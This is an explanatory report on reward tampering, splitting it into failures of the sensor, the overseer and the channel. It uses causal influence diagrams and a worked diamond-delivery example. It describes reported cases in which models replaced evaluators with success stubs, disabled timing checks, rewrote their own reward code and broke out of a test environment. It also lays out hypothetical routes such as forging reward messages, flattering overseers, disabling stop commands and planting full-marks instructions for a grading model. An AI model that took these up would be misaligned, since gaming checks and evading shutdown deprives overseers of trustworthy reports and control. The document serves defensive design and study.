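# Tampering with the overseer, the channel or the sensor: telling the three failures apart and removing the incentive for each

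## How feedback reaches an agent and where it can be falsified

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Developers first used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and now also use it to train large language models. For a language model, the policy is the model, and an action is a piece of text, a command or an edit to a file.

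Designers intend an agent's reward to reflect how well it does a task. But the people and machines that produce the reward are part of the world the agent acts in. Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task.

### From the world to the learner

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control. Suppose the owner watches the robot through a camera. The camera is the sensor. It turns part of the state of the world, which includes the dirt on the kitchen floor, into an image. The owner is the overseer, who looks at the image and judges how well the robot has cleaned. The remote control and its radio link are the channel, which carries the judgement to the software that updates the robot's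 policy. The owner hopes the robot will affect only the dirt, but nothing in the arrangement so far keeps it from affecting the camera, the owner or the remote.

The chain has the same parts when developers train language models, though it looks different. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) separates training against a learned judge from training against a program. With a learned judge, people compare answers, developers fit a second model to their preferences, and this reward model scores the agent. With a program, a developer writes a check in advance, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, so the overseer judges before training starts and the code applies that judgement. The channel therefore includes reward code and reward models as well as feedback messages, later updates and stop commands. In a programming task, the sensor may be as simple as the timer that measures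 how fast the agent's code runs.

Two rules for assigning reward can be in play at once. The intended reward function is the rule that would reward the task the designer wants, and the implemented reward function is the rule that actually produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward that the agent receives at time t as

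Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the setting of the implemented reward function at that moment. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ⋆), with Θ⋆ fixed by what the designer wants. A standard agent maximises the expected sum of the Rₜ. The intended setting Θ⋆ does not occur in that sum.

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds there times one parameter, plus the number of rocks there times another. The designer wants diamonds, so the intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each parameter is a tile on the grid that flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, but an agent that has set both parameters to +1 receives 3. Everitt and colleagues show that the optimal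 course for a standard agent is to set both parameters to +1 and then push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without tampering with any part of the feedback chain, by scoring well on a badly specified objective. This is called gaming. Everitt and Hutter describe an example from the video game CoastRunners, where the designers wanted an agent to win a boat race. The trained agent instead steered in a small circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points and crashing into other boats. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a badly chosen objective.

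Compare a case from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gave o3, a model from OpenAI, a set of programming-contest problems. The model replaced the function that evaluates solutions with a stub that always reports success, submitted a trivial program, and printed an accuracy of 1.0. Here the objective, correct solutions, was sound, and the agent got its score by changing the process that applied it. (METR's scores did not feed back into the model's training. METR reads such behaviour as a habit that the model acquired when earlier training rewarded it.)

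Whether an agent's influence counts as tampering depends on what the designer expected the agent to leave alone. For the reward function, Everitt and colleagues assume a set of conditions under which the implemented rule will come to match the intended one, for example that the agent does not edit the source code or avoid the user who would correct it. An agent tampers if its influence makes one of these conditions fail. For the sensor, they assume an intended range of variation in how observations relate to the features of the world that matter. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within this range, while a robot that tapes a picture over the lens does not. A cleaning robot that points its camera only at clean parts of the room is harder to classify, and a designer who has never said where the camera should point has no principled way to do it.

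Scores alone also can't show which failure occurred. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts language models into small grid worlds that keep two scores, the reward the agent observes and a hidden one that tracks what the designers want. In one world, a hazardous shortcut raises the observed score when the supervisor is away. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed score and 13.39 on the hidden one because it took the shortcut whether or not anyone supervised. In another world, where the agent waters tomatoes and can corrupt its own observations of them, the same model averaged 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one. Both gaps are large, and it takes knowledge of how each world works to tell that the first lets the agent game the reward while the second lets it falsify an observation.

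### One example for each link

**The overseer.** A recommendation system that learns from "likes" can get more of them by serving better content or by influencing its users' mood so that they like more of whatever it serves. Everitt and colleagues suggest that social media may do the second, but this is still a hypothesis. If so, the likes arrive unaltered and the users see the posts as they are, but the system has changed how they judge them.

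An agent can falsify feedback in the **channel** that carries it. For example, an agent might receive updates to its reward function from its manufacturer over a wireless link, work out how to write its own update, and install a reward function that always returns the maximum. The manufacturer's opinion of the agent hasn't changed, but it no longer reaches the agent. The replaced evaluator in METR's test is a real example of this.

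**The sensor.** Everitt and Hutter imagine a surveillance agent that earns reward when its cameras record less crime, and that short-circuits the cameras. METR saw a real case on a smaller scale when it asked o3 for a fast routine to run on a graphics processor. The model switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so its code appeared to finish almost instantly. The same submission searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. This second part was cheating but not tampering, because copying an answer leaves the scoring process unchanged.

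Other writers divide the chain differently. Everitt and colleagues use "reward function tampering" both for rewriting reward code and for influencing the feedback that trains it, so the term covers both the overseer and the channel. Their "RF-input tampering" is tampering with the sensor. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) comes closer to naming each link separately. It uses "wireheading" for rewriting the reward function's code, "feedback tampering" for influencing the users who train a reward model, and "input tampering" as a third category. But Everitt and colleagues also count the forged wireless update as feedback tampering, even though it doesn't influence any users.

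"Reward hacking", the most common term in current work on language models, is broader than any of these. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. This was bad conduct but didn't involve any link of the feedback chain, so a designer can't tell from such a rate how often a model tampers.

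### Drawing the chain

Drawing a design as a causal influence diagram can show which of these routes it leaves open. The diagram is a graph with no directed loops and three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent maximises, and circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond represents causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The policy can depend only on this information.

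The textbook diagram of reinforcement learning, for an agent that decides twice, has two squares for the actions, A₁ and A₂, three circles for the states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and three diamonds for the rewards, R₁, R₂ and R₃. Each new state depends on the previous state and action, so solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and from S₂ and A₂ to S₃. A solid arrow also runs from each state to its reward. Dotted arrows run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂ because the agent sees the current state before it acts. Every path from A₁ to a reward passes through S₂, so the agent can raise its reward only by changing the world.

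Now put the feedback chain in. Between S₂ and R₂ insert a circle O₂ for the observation and a circle J₂ for the overseer's judgement, so that the arrows run S₂ → O₂ → J₂ → R₂. Then add three more circles: the condition of the sensor, with an arrow into O₂; the overseer's way of judging, with an arrow into J₂; and the condition of the channel, with an arrow into R₂. The remaining question is whether A₁ can reach any of them. If the robot can touch the camera, draw an arrow from A₁ to the condition of the sensor, and a route to reward appears that bypasses the dirt:

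A₁ → condition of the sensor → O₂ → J₂ → R₂

An arrow from A₁ to the overseer's way of judging, or to the condition of the channel, opens a similar route further down.

Such a route means that the agent might tamper, but doesn't prove that it will. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, but there may be no actual dependence, or tampering may lose the agent more reward than it gains. If no directed path runs from a decision through a variable to a reward, however, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing that variable. The formal test for an instrumental control incentive builds on this fact. The conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. If a designer forgets that the robot can reach the camera, the diagram will make a design that is open to tampering look safe.

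### Where the problem came from

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into what Everitt and colleagues call the brain's pleasure center and let the rats press a button to stimulate it. The rats kept pressing it and neglected food and sleep. Schmidhuber may have been the first designer of artificial agents to encounter the problem, in work published in 2007 on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. He proposed that the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations.

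For some years, researchers studied each kind of tampering separately. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) rightly criticizes this work for relying mostly on philosophical arguments or on mathematical models made for one kind of interference, and it credits Everitt and Hutter's 2018 work with a first step towards a unified treatment. Everitt and Hutter drew the whole feedback process as a causal graph and checked whether the agent could corrupt each signal and function in it, but they still needed separate theorems to establish the agent's incentives. Everitt and colleagues later rebuilt the analysis using causal influence diagrams, which mark the decisions and the objective so that incentives can be inferred from the graph.

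*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to gaming. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, and under a curriculum that ordinary training might never reproduce, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it.

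### Why designers do not rely on isolation alone

The obvious defence is to put the reward process out of the agent's reach, for example by making the test files read-only, keeping the scoring code on another machine or encrypting the messages. This is a good defence and often the simplest. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies an intervention on a model's internals, deliberately let the model overwrite the tests that graded it, but acknowledges that restricting such permissions is generally simpler. METR's results also suggest that isolation helps. It found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function as on another set, where it occurred in 0.7% of runs. METR gives the visible code as one possible reason, alongside harder tasks and different supporting software, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of isolation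 alone.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. A recent incident gives this forecast some support. The news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

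Isolation can also secure the reward channel but leave the overseer exposed. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a household robot's remote works only with the owner's fingerprint, and the rewards travel over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one each time it gets less than the maximum reward. Encryption does not help, because the robot is influencing the owner and the messages it receives are authentic. An overseer who has to judge the agent's work cannot be isolated from its effects.

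Training still rewards whatever scores well, and there is evidence that models come to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of o3 from late in training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

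Incentive removal changes the agent's objective or training so that tampering no longer raises what the agent optimises. In Schmidhuber's proposal, the agent scores every imagined future with its current reward function, so a future in which it has rewritten that function scores no higher because of the rewriting itself. Barriers to tampering have to be stronger than the agent they contain, whereas an agent with nothing to gain from tampering does not become more dangerous in this respect as its abilities grow. Everitt and colleagues claim this property for their designs, under assumptions that a real system may not meet. These designs also do not prevent gaming. For example, an agent in a boat race can still steer in circles to collect points even if it has no incentive to alter the score counter.

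## Drawing the diagram and identifying the failure

To remove an incentive to tamper, a designer first has to find out which incentives the design creates. Doing this with a causal influence diagram takes four steps: listing the variables, adding a parameter for each link of the feedback chain, drawing the arrows, and following them from action to reward.

### The four steps

The first things to draw are the agent's decisions, the reward that training maximises, and everything else that matters to the task or the feedback. The reward belongs in the diagram even if the agent no longer receives it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that an agent whose training has ended still acts as if it were maximising the old reward. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", but one that helps predict what the agent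 will do.

Then give each link a parameter, which is a variable whose value settles how that link works. Let σ be the parameter of the sensor, ω that of the overseer and κ that of the channel. With S for the state of the world, the chain becomes

O = observe(S; σ)

J = judge(O; ω)

R = transmit(J; κ)

where O is the observation, J the judgement and R the reward. Everitt and colleagues use the same device with two parameters, one for the observation and one for the reward function. Textbook diagrams have neither, because they assume that these relationships never change.

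The designer has to identify the reward parameters, because no algorithm will do it. Everitt and colleagues note that in the grid world with rocks and diamonds, stepping on the parameter tiles counts as tampering only because the designer interprets those tiles as the reward function. The same is true of a test file or a camera, so it is worth writing down at this stage what the agent is supposed to leave alone.

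Since the graph can't contain loops, anything that changes over time needs one circle per time step, so ω becomes ω₁, ω₂ and so on. The agent's first action can have an arrow to ω₂ but not to ω₁, whose value is already set when the agent acts.

For each pair of variables X and Y, the diagram needs an arrow from X to Y if changing X while everything else stays the same could change Y. An unnecessary arrow causes a false alarm, but a missing one hides a route to reward, so an arrow should be left out only for a definite reason, for example that the agent cannot write to a file.

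Designers can adapt the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019 for many proposed training schemes. In their diagram of reward modelling, an action can influence a later reward through the feedback data that trains the reward model, but human preferences are a fixed quantity. A designer who uses this diagram for a system that talks to its users every day should replace that quantity with ω₁, ω₂ and so on, and add arrows to them from the agent's actions. Otherwise, the diagram will rule out tampering with the overseer by assumption.

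The last step is to look for directed paths from an action to a reward. The designer wants the agent to use the path that runs through the state of the world. Every path through σ, ω or κ is a possible way to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that if every path from a variable to a reward runs through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can only have an incentive to make the variable more informative. For example, a robot that uses its camera only for steering benefits from a clean lens but not from a picture taped over it. If the reward also depends on the camera, a second path bypasses the robot's decisions, and the conclusion no longer holds.

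### A constructed example: delivering diamonds

The following example is constructed, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. An agent has two steps in which to deliver diamonds to a box. Each step of work delivers 2 diamonds. At the end, a camera counts the diamonds, an overseer reads the count and gives a rating, and a message carries the rating to the agent as its reward:

camera count = diamonds delivered + camera error

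rating = generosity × camera count

received reward = rating + channel error

The camera error corresponds to σ, the overseer's generosity to ω and the channel error to κ. Normally both errors are 0 and generosity is 1.

The agent always works in the second step, so it only decides what to do in the first. It can work, flatter the overseer (which raises generosity to 2.5), tape pictures of diamonds to the lens (which sets the camera error to 4), or forge the message (which sets the channel error to 5).

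| First step | Diamonds delivered | Camera count | Rating | Received reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 + 0 = **4** |
| Flatter the overseer | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 5 + 0 = **5** |
| Tape the lens | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 + 0 = **6** |
| Forge the message | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 + 5 = **7** |

An agent that maximises its received reward will forge the message. The designer, who cares about diamonds, would put work first and be indifferent between the other three courses, since each of them costs 2 diamonds. The diagram has four paths from the decision to the reward:

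decision → diamonds → camera count → rating → reward

decision → camera error → camera count → rating → reward

decision → generosity → rating → reward

decision → channel error → reward

### The formal definition of the incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by adding functions to the causal influence diagram. The result is a structural causal influence model. Each circle and diamond has a function that computes that node's value from the nodes with arrows into it, and random noise represents whatever the diagram leaves out. The three equations in the diamond example are such functions. The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy.

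Let D be the decision, X some variable and U the total utility. X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d. U with the subscript X_d, written U[X_d] here, is the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. If X is a user's opinion, U[X_d] is the number of clicks the system's actual selection of posts would get if a different selection, d, had shaped the user's opinion. Here d affects the clicks only through the opinion.

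There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*( U[X_d] | pa ) ≠ E_π*( U | pa )

where E_π* is the expected value under that policy and pa stands for what the agent observes when it decides. The formula does not specify which d it refers to. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, are more explicit in an earlier version: for each optimal policy, there must be at least one observation of positive probability and one alternative decision d for which the two sides differ.

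In the diamond example, the optimal decision is to forge the message, for a reward of 7. Keep that decision, and change one variable at a time to the value it would have had under a different decision:

- With the channel error that work would have produced, the reward is 2 + 0 = 2.
- With the camera error that taping would have produced, it is (2 + 4) + 5 = 11.
- With the generosity that flattery would have produced, it is 2.5 × 2 + 5 = 10.
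- With the number of diamonds that work would have delivered, it is 4 + 5 = 9.

None of these equals 7, so the agent has an incentive on all four variables. The designer wants only the incentive on the diamonds. The agent also has an incentive on the camera error and on generosity, even though an agent that forges the message changes neither.

The reason is that the definition ignores what the agent must give up to influence a variable. Suppose that taping the lens is the only way to tamper, and that it produces a camera error of just 1. Taping then earns 2 + 1 = 3, while work earns 4, so the agent works. But honest work plus a camera error of 1 would earn 5, so by the definition the incentive remains. An agent that found a quicker way to tape the lens would act on that incentive. The definition is therefore cautious, which is useful for a designer who does not know what the agent will be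 able to do later.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention, which is closer to what an agent is trying to achieve. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. If the channel error were 5 whatever the agent did, work would earn 4 + 5 = 9 and the agent would have no reason to forge, so it forges in order to produce the channel error. The loss of 2 diamonds is a side effect, because guaranteeing the same loss under work would make work less attractive. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is identical to the test for an instrumental control incentive, so a diagram alone cannot distinguish the two.

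### What a path does and does not prove

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model fitting the diagram has the incentive.

A missing path rules out an incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's choice doesn't affect X, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to any utility node, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In either case, U[X_d] equals U, so the two expectations are equal. The proof assumes nothing about the functions, so it holds for every model that fits the diagram.

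In the other direction, the proof constructs particular functions for which the incentive exists. Other functions on the same diagram may produce none, so a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. If the overseer in the diamond example gave a rating of 4 regardless of the count, it would still be reasonable to draw an arrow from count to rating as a precaution, but the agent would gain nothing from a camera error. Everitt and colleagues mention another exception: if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent has no reason to rewrite it.

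A path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The three tampering paths in the example look much alike, although forging gains the agent 7 and flattery 5. Holtman found a related limit in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). His diagram of an agent with a safety layer fitted the baseline agent without the layer equally well. The two agents differed in their functions, and a diagram can't show that difference. So if a design is meant to cancel an incentive by balancing one quantity against another, its designer has to check the arithmetic rather than rely on the diagram.

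An agent can still tamper even when it provably has no incentive to. Suppose that the overseer never gives more than 4 and that taping the lens is the only way to tamper. Work and taping both earn 4, because the overseer cuts the 6 from taping to 4. An agent that works would gain nothing from a camera error, and the definition requires an incentive to be present under every optimal policy, so there is no incentive on the camera error. But the agent has no reason to prefer work, and if it happens to tape the lens, the designer loses 2 diamonds.

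The diagram also cannot rule out harmful side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Destroying the car did not help Bob get the money, but Alice still lost it. To account for side effects, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) add a condition in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Removing the incentive on a variable makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Whether a variable is stable cannot be determined from the diagram.

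The theorem covers a single decision. The diamond example has only one because the agent's second step is fixed. For an agent that acts many times, the analyst can treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision, or assume a policy for all later steps and examine the current step.

This all assumes that the arrows are right, and records of the agent's behaviour may not be enough to check them. Suppose that in the diamond example an agent sometimes works and sometimes tapes the lens. In the records, the reward is 4 whenever the camera error is 0, and 6 whenever it is 4. This fits both the diagram above and one in which taping raises the reward by some other route and the camera error has no effect. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* discusses such a pair of diagrams, which give the same joint distribution of all the variables under every policy but imply different incentives. To decide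 between them, someone other than the agent has to intervene. If a technician tapes the pictures to the lens while the agent works in both steps, the reward will be 8 if the camera error affects it and 4 if it does not.

### Reach and the value of control

To meet the test, a variable must be one the agent can influence, and it must matter to the agent's utility. An older concept, the value of control, lacks the first requirement. A variable has positive value of control if an agent able to set it could gain utility by doing so. The 2019 paper on agent incentives in single-action settings called this an intervention incentive. Carey and colleagues object that it includes things an agent cannot bring about. For instance, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation.

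This objection is sound for predicting what an agent will do, but the older concept helps explain why isolation and incentive removal are different remedies. Sealing the channel in the diamond example deletes the arrow from the decision to the channel error, which removes the instrumental control incentive. The arrow from the channel error to the reward remains, so the value of control is as large as before. If the agent finds a gap in the seal, forging the message yields 7 again. Incentive removal changes the objective instead, for example by evaluating the agent's choices with a parameter frozen at a fixed value, so that exploiting a gap in the seal earns no extra reward.

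### Three questions for classifying a case

The diagram is a tool for examining a design in advance. After an incident, the same chain yields three questions:

- **Sensor:** Does the record match the world?
- **Overseer:** Does the overseer judge that record as they would have without the agent's influence?
- **Channel:** Does the signal received match the judgement given?

Each question takes the output of the earlier links as given. The diamond example has 2 diamonds. When the agent tapes the lens, the camera records 6 and the overseer gives a rating of 6. The rating is wrong, but the overseer would give it for any record of 6 diamonds, so only the sensor has failed. When the agent flatters the overseer, the camera correctly records 2 but the overseer gives 5, so the overseer has failed. When the agent forges the message, the overseer sends 2 but the agent receives 7, so the channel has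 failed. If the answer to all three questions is yes and the agent still scored well without doing the task, it is usually a case of gaming.

Consider an agent that reports it has fixed a bug when it has changed nothing. The overseer reads only the report and approves. The failure is in the sensor, because the report was the overseer's only view of the code and did not match it. The overseer now believes something false, but the agent did not tamper with the overseer, since an overseer who had never dealt with this agent would have approved the same report.

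A persuasive wrong answer is harder to classify. The overseer reads exactly what the agent wrote, and the rating arrives unaltered, so the classification depends on whether the agent changed the overseer. If the overseer has always given high marks for confident prose, an answer that exploits this existing weakness is gaming. If the agent flatters the overseer or wears down their doubts until they accept what they would otherwise have rejected, it has tampered with the overseer. One possible test is to have the overseer rate unrelated answers before and after the exchange. This would reveal a general drop in standards but could miss persuasion confined to one topic. If the answer cites an experiment that never took place, it also contains a false record.

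Suppose next that an overseer sees what an agent is doing, decides that it should stop and sends the command, but the agent has disabled the program that receives commands. The record is accurate and the overseer's judgement is sound, but the command does not arrive, so this is a failure of the channel. The agent could also have avoided being stopped by hiding the activity that alarmed the overseer, which would be tampering with the sensor, or by influencing the overseer until they no longer wanted to stop it, which would be tampering with the overseer.

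Whether editing a test causes a channel failure or a sensor failure depends on who uses the result. The function that o3 replaced in METR's test applied the developer's standard automatically, so it was part of the channel. But if a programmer reads the test results to decide whether to accept the code, the test is an instrument for observing the code. Editing it falsifies the record, so the failure is in the sensor.

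The same edit to a file can be tampering with the sensor or with the channel, depending on whether the file comes before or after the overseer's judgment. If an auditor reads a log of the agent's commands to judge its conduct, deleting a line from the log is tampering with the sensor. If the file instead stores the auditor's ratings until the next training run, changing a line is tampering with the channel.

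### How older categories fit

Of the two types of tampering that Everitt and colleagues distinguish, tampering with the input corresponds to the sensor. Tampering with the reward function, including what they call feedback tampering, divides between the overseer and the channel:

| What the agent does | Type in Everitt and colleagues | Narrower name | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes how users judge, and so what they teach the reward function | Reward function | Feedback tampering | Overseer |
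| Forges an update from the manufacturer | Reward function | Feedback tampering | Channel |
| Avoids the user who would correct its reward function | Reward function | Feedback tampering | Channel |
| Rewrites the reward function's source code | Reward function | Wireheading | Channel |
| Tapes fake diamonds to the lens | Input | Delusion box problem | Sensor |

There is a technical reason to separate the reward function from the relationship between the world and an observation. A reward function written in code takes a string of bits, so anyone can query it on any input, including a description of an imagined future. The relationship between the world and an observation is much harder to query because its input is the world itself. This matters because some remedies depend on scoring imagined futures.

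By this criterion, though, a human overseer is more like the sensor than the reward code. No one can run a person on ten thousand imagined records to see what they would say, and a model fitted to the person's past ratings only gives an estimate. A remedy that works for code may therefore not work for the overseer, which is a good reason to treat the two separately even though both belong to Everitt and colleagues' first type.

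Everitt and colleagues also describe tampering with the input as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent fools an intact reward function. In this report, taping the lens isn't gaming, because the sensor is part of the feedback process. The difference is only in terminology, but readers comparing results across papers need to know which definition each paper uses.

"Wireheading" is even less settled, so a designer cannot tell from the word alone which part to repair. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, uses it to mean taking direct control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. A tile in its test world lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every reward it perceives is about 10¹⁶. Despite the mention of sensors, the three questions place this case in the channel, because the agent replaces the reward itself and leaves the evidence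 for it unchanged. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how rewards "are computed or observed", which again combines the sensor with the channel.

### A formalism without links

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) models reward learning without dividing the feedback chain into links. The agent learns its reward function while acting on it, and the learning process is represented as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the complete history of actions and observations. The key question is whether the agent's policy can influence the result.

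The process is riggable if the reward function the agent expects to end up with depends on its policy. Armstrong and colleagues liken this to an incentive for feedback tampering. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's history can reveal but not change. With μ for the environment, h for the history, ξ for the agent's prior beliefs about environments and η for the rule that links environments to reward functions, this means that

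P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still open to influence.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. But the answer to all three classifying questions is yes, because the child hears the mother correctly, she judges as she always would have, and she has seen nothing false. The three questions are about an overseer who has already been identified, so when several people could give feedback, the designer must also check whether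 the agent can choose among them.

The questions also identify tampering in some cases that the test for riggability misses. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess-playing agent plays and which side's victory earns it reward. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to swap the rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has an incentive to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. By the channel question, this is clearly tampering, since the agent receives the opposite of the reward that the toss was meant to assign. Armstrong and colleagues use the example to argue that unriggability is too weak and that designers should aim for uninfluenceable learning.

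This formalism does not represent the sensor separately. Its reward functions take a history as input, and the history contains the agent's observations, whether or not they are accurate. An agent could have an uninfluenceable learning process, learn the right reward function for delivering diamonds, and still collect a high reward by taping pictures of diamonds to its lens.

### What the split gains and where it blurs

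Separating the three links is useful because each needs a different check. In the diamond example, a person who counts the diamonds by hand will find 2 where the camera recorded 6, which reveals the taped lens. Comparing the rating sent with the reward received will expose the forged message, since one is 2 and the other 7. Neither check detects flattery, because the camera correctly recorded 2 diamonds and the agent received the same 5 that the overseer sent. Someone who has had no contact with the agent has to rate the same record to detect it. A designer who thought only about the reward function and its input might install the first two checks and assume they were enough.

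Tampering with the overseer is harder to distinguish from tampering with the channel when a model does the grading. A reward model fitted to people's preferences carries their judgement to the agent, so it belongs to the channel. But developers can also ask a language model to grade answers by its own standards, in which case it may have no human judgement of those answers to carry. Suppose an agent adds a sentence to its answer telling the grading model to award full marks. This is tampering with the channel if the model stands in for people, but tampering with the overseer if the model is itself the judge. The designer can't classify the case without first deciding whose judgement is meant to direct the agent.

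Failures can also spread from one link to another over time. An overseer who sees months of flawless camera counts may come to trust the agent and stop looking closely. If the agent produced those counts by taping the lens, the diagram now has a path from the decision through the camera error and the observations to how the overseer later judges. The answer to both the sensor question and the overseer question is then no, although the agent never acted on the overseer directly. Removing the tape stops the false records, but the overseer may go on trusting the agent too much.

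## When the agent changes how the overseer judges

An overseer has to see an agent's work to judge it, and what they see can change how they judge the next piece. In the diamond example, flattery raised the overseer's generosity to 2.5 and the agent's reward to 5. The effect followed the path decision → generosity → rating → reward.

When people use a system every day, the agent can repeatedly influence how they judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a changing state, ωₜ (θₜ in the paper). The state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person's state, and the person at time t scores events with the reward function for ωₜ.

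In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores the first such item at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further item at +100. The total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks optimise this kind of sum, since every click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

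### Teaching and flattery on the same diagram

Suppose the agent in the diamond example spends its first step showing the overseer a price list. The overseer concludes that diamonds of this cut are worth 2.5 times what they had thought, and generosity rises to 2.5. The agent then delivers 2 diamonds and earns 5. The arrows and numbers are all the same as with flattery, but if the price list is genuine, most people would say the agent has informed the overseer.

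Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. The influence can look desirable if the story changes, even when the mathematics stays the same. For instance, Bob might hate reminders to exercise but be glad of them once he is fit. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. We can use the mathematics to identify such cases, but not to decide which version of Bob should choose.

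Intention doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation. In Ward and colleagues' sense, a good teacher intends to change a pupil's beliefs just as a swindler intends to change a victim's. One common definition of manipulation adds that the influence is covert, which roughly means that it bypasses the person's reasoning. A designer could try to represent this in a causal diagram by splitting the overseer's circle into beliefs, values and mood, and treating any arrow from the agent to mood as tampering. That would catch flattery but miss a one-sided selection of true facts, which works through beliefs.

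*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It holds that an exchange with an assistant disempowers a person to the extent that it moves them towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. By this standard, deferring to the assistant or changing a habit is not harmful in itself. This is closer to what people object to in manipulation, but to apply it a designer must know what is true and what the person values, and a causal diagram does not include that information.

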